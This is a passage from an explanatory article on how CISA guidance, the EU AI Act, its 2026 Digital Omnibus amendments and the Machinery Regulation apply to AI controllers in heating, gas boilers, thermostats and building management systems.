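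### The joint guidance of December 2025

Guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies is mostly cautious about AI. The agencies advise against using language models in safety decisions because a model can produce a plausible but false answer. They are less strict about other kinds of AI, and note that some modern local controllers already run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. The guidance places language models mainly in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the control system.

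The agencies state in their guidance that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Operators should keep an inventory of every AI component and whatever relies on it. They should log each component's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. They need to know the conditions in which the AI gives wrong answers. The agencies urge particular caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it.

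Adding an AI creates new ways for the whole system to fail. Under the advice on failsafes, staff should cover these in their existing safety and emergency procedures, including how to switch off or replace the AI. For the example building, that could be one page of instructions in the plant room for the caretaker, covering how to disconnect the AI controller and what the flats' heating should do next.

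The agencies also want operators to demand contracts that let them disable AI features and require suppliers to disclose any discovery that their AI can take inappropriate actions. Owners of ordinary buildings could copy both terms at little cost.

The guidance has no legal force, and the agencies state that following it is voluntary. They wrote it for critical infrastructure, but their definition of operational technology includes building management and fire control systems. It gives no failure rates or pass marks. One of its main recommendations is to put a person in the loop, which suits a change to a heating schedule but is too slow for a refrigerant leak.

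### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties mainly on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, make logging possible, design for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't set a maximum probability of failure on demand (PFD).

A building's AI can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment before sale, such as a gas boiler, or a safety component in the running of critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of heating.

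Both sets of rules will apply later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new deadlines:

| AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

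The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Union also kept a generous exemption for systems already on sale. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a combustion optimiser in July 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. Since a boiler can last for decades, exempt systems may be in use for a long time.

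The new law also changes the definition of a safety component. An AI system qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems that only optimise performance, automate tasks or add convenience don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by calling its product an energy saver.

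The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this test to gas heating. They came out in May, before the new definition became law, but use much the same reasoning. An AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component if, given the appliance's design, a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. An AI that only schedules heating around a household's habits doesn't count, as long as its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills.

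Gas appliances need an independent assessment before sale, so the combustion optimiser would meet both conditions and be high-risk. The European Commission would treat AI supplied as a software update, an add-on or a remote service in the same way as AI built into the boiler. A cloud service that adjusts the burner's mix of air and gas could therefore be high-risk even if the boiler's manufacturer wasn't involved.

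The wording also gives manufacturers a reason to separate safeguards from AI. If a fixed burner control reliably shuts off the gas before carbon monoxide builds up, a fault in the optimiser is much less likely to endanger anyone. The manufacturer could then argue that the optimiser isn't a safety component. A regulator should want to see a test in which a technician makes the AI command the opposite of what is safe.

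### Heating networks and data centres

The category of critical infrastructure is narrower than the phrase "supply of heating" suggests. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls it a "narrow gateway" with several conditions, all of which an AI must meet. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, explains that the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, so tools that only inform or optimise don't qualify.

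A district heating company's AI would probably be high-risk if it closes valves when pressure becomes dangerous, but probably not if it only forecasts the next day's demand. A boiler room serving one block of flats is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, though a plant serving a whole neighbourhood is harder to classify.

The European Commission's help page *Critical Infrastructure* gives only one example from heating plants, a patrol robot that detects problems but can't intervene. The robot is not high-risk. A tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines is also not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it.

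An AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is classed as high-risk. The same AI in an office block would not fall into this category, even though the block may have far more people inside. The category depends on how important the infrastructure is, which is a poor guide to the danger to people in the building.

Some of the European Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It lists an AI that finds anomalies in electricity-grid data and supports decisions about critical functions as high-risk, but lists one that finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check as not high-risk. The difference seems to be how directly the output leads to a safety decision. A company whose product sorts alarms for a heating network should get legal advice before relying on either example.

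### Machinery from January 2027

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It could cover large fans and other powered equipment in a plant room. For machines whose behaviour changes through learning, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine must not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. These requirements are close to the principle that an AI controller must never be able to edit a safeguard's limits.

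Until this summer, AI in machinery was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's detailed requirements. The new law moves those requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write them, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For about a year and a half, manufacturers will have to follow the regulation's general safety rules without the more detailed ones for high-risk AI.

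### Ordinary offices and homes

The AI controller in an ordinary office or home will usually not be high-risk. The European Commission's draft excludes most AI in consumer thermostats from that category because a failure is likely to cause only inconvenience or discomfort. The Nest failure showed that this is too optimistic about heating. A footnote in the draft does accept that a thermostat may be a safety component, depending on its design and on foreseeable use by children and vulnerable people.

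Even then, a thermostat would probably fail the second condition. Wireless thermostats normally come under the EU's rules for radio equipment, which let manufacturers assess the electrical and physical safety of their own products. An independent test only for radio interference doesn't count, under a clause the EU added this year. The law can therefore treat a thermostat in an eighty-year-old's flat as low-risk because of its product type, regardless of what would happen if it stopped the heating.

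An AI agent that coordinates a whole building is harder to classify. It may be able to disable a smoke interlock, and under the draft guidelines, preventing a protective response counts as endangering people. But a building is not one of the regulated products, so the agent may not be part of any product that would bring it under the rules. Fire codes, gas regulations and ordinary product-safety law still apply to the equipment it controls.

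The AI Act requires organisations that use AI, even ordinary offices, to take measures to help their staff understand it, although the European Union no longer expects them to ensure a particular level of understanding. For a building owner, this could mean teaching the caretaker what the AI controller can change and how to turn it off. The duty does not apply to a household using an AI thermostat.

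An installer can also become a provider without intending to. Suppose a contractor connects an AI agent sold for energy reports to a gas boiler so that it adjusts the combustion. If that makes the system high-risk, the contractor takes on the provider's duties once those duties take effect. The original supplier normally has to help with documentation and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. A contractor should therefore read the supplier's terms before connecting the agent to the boiler.
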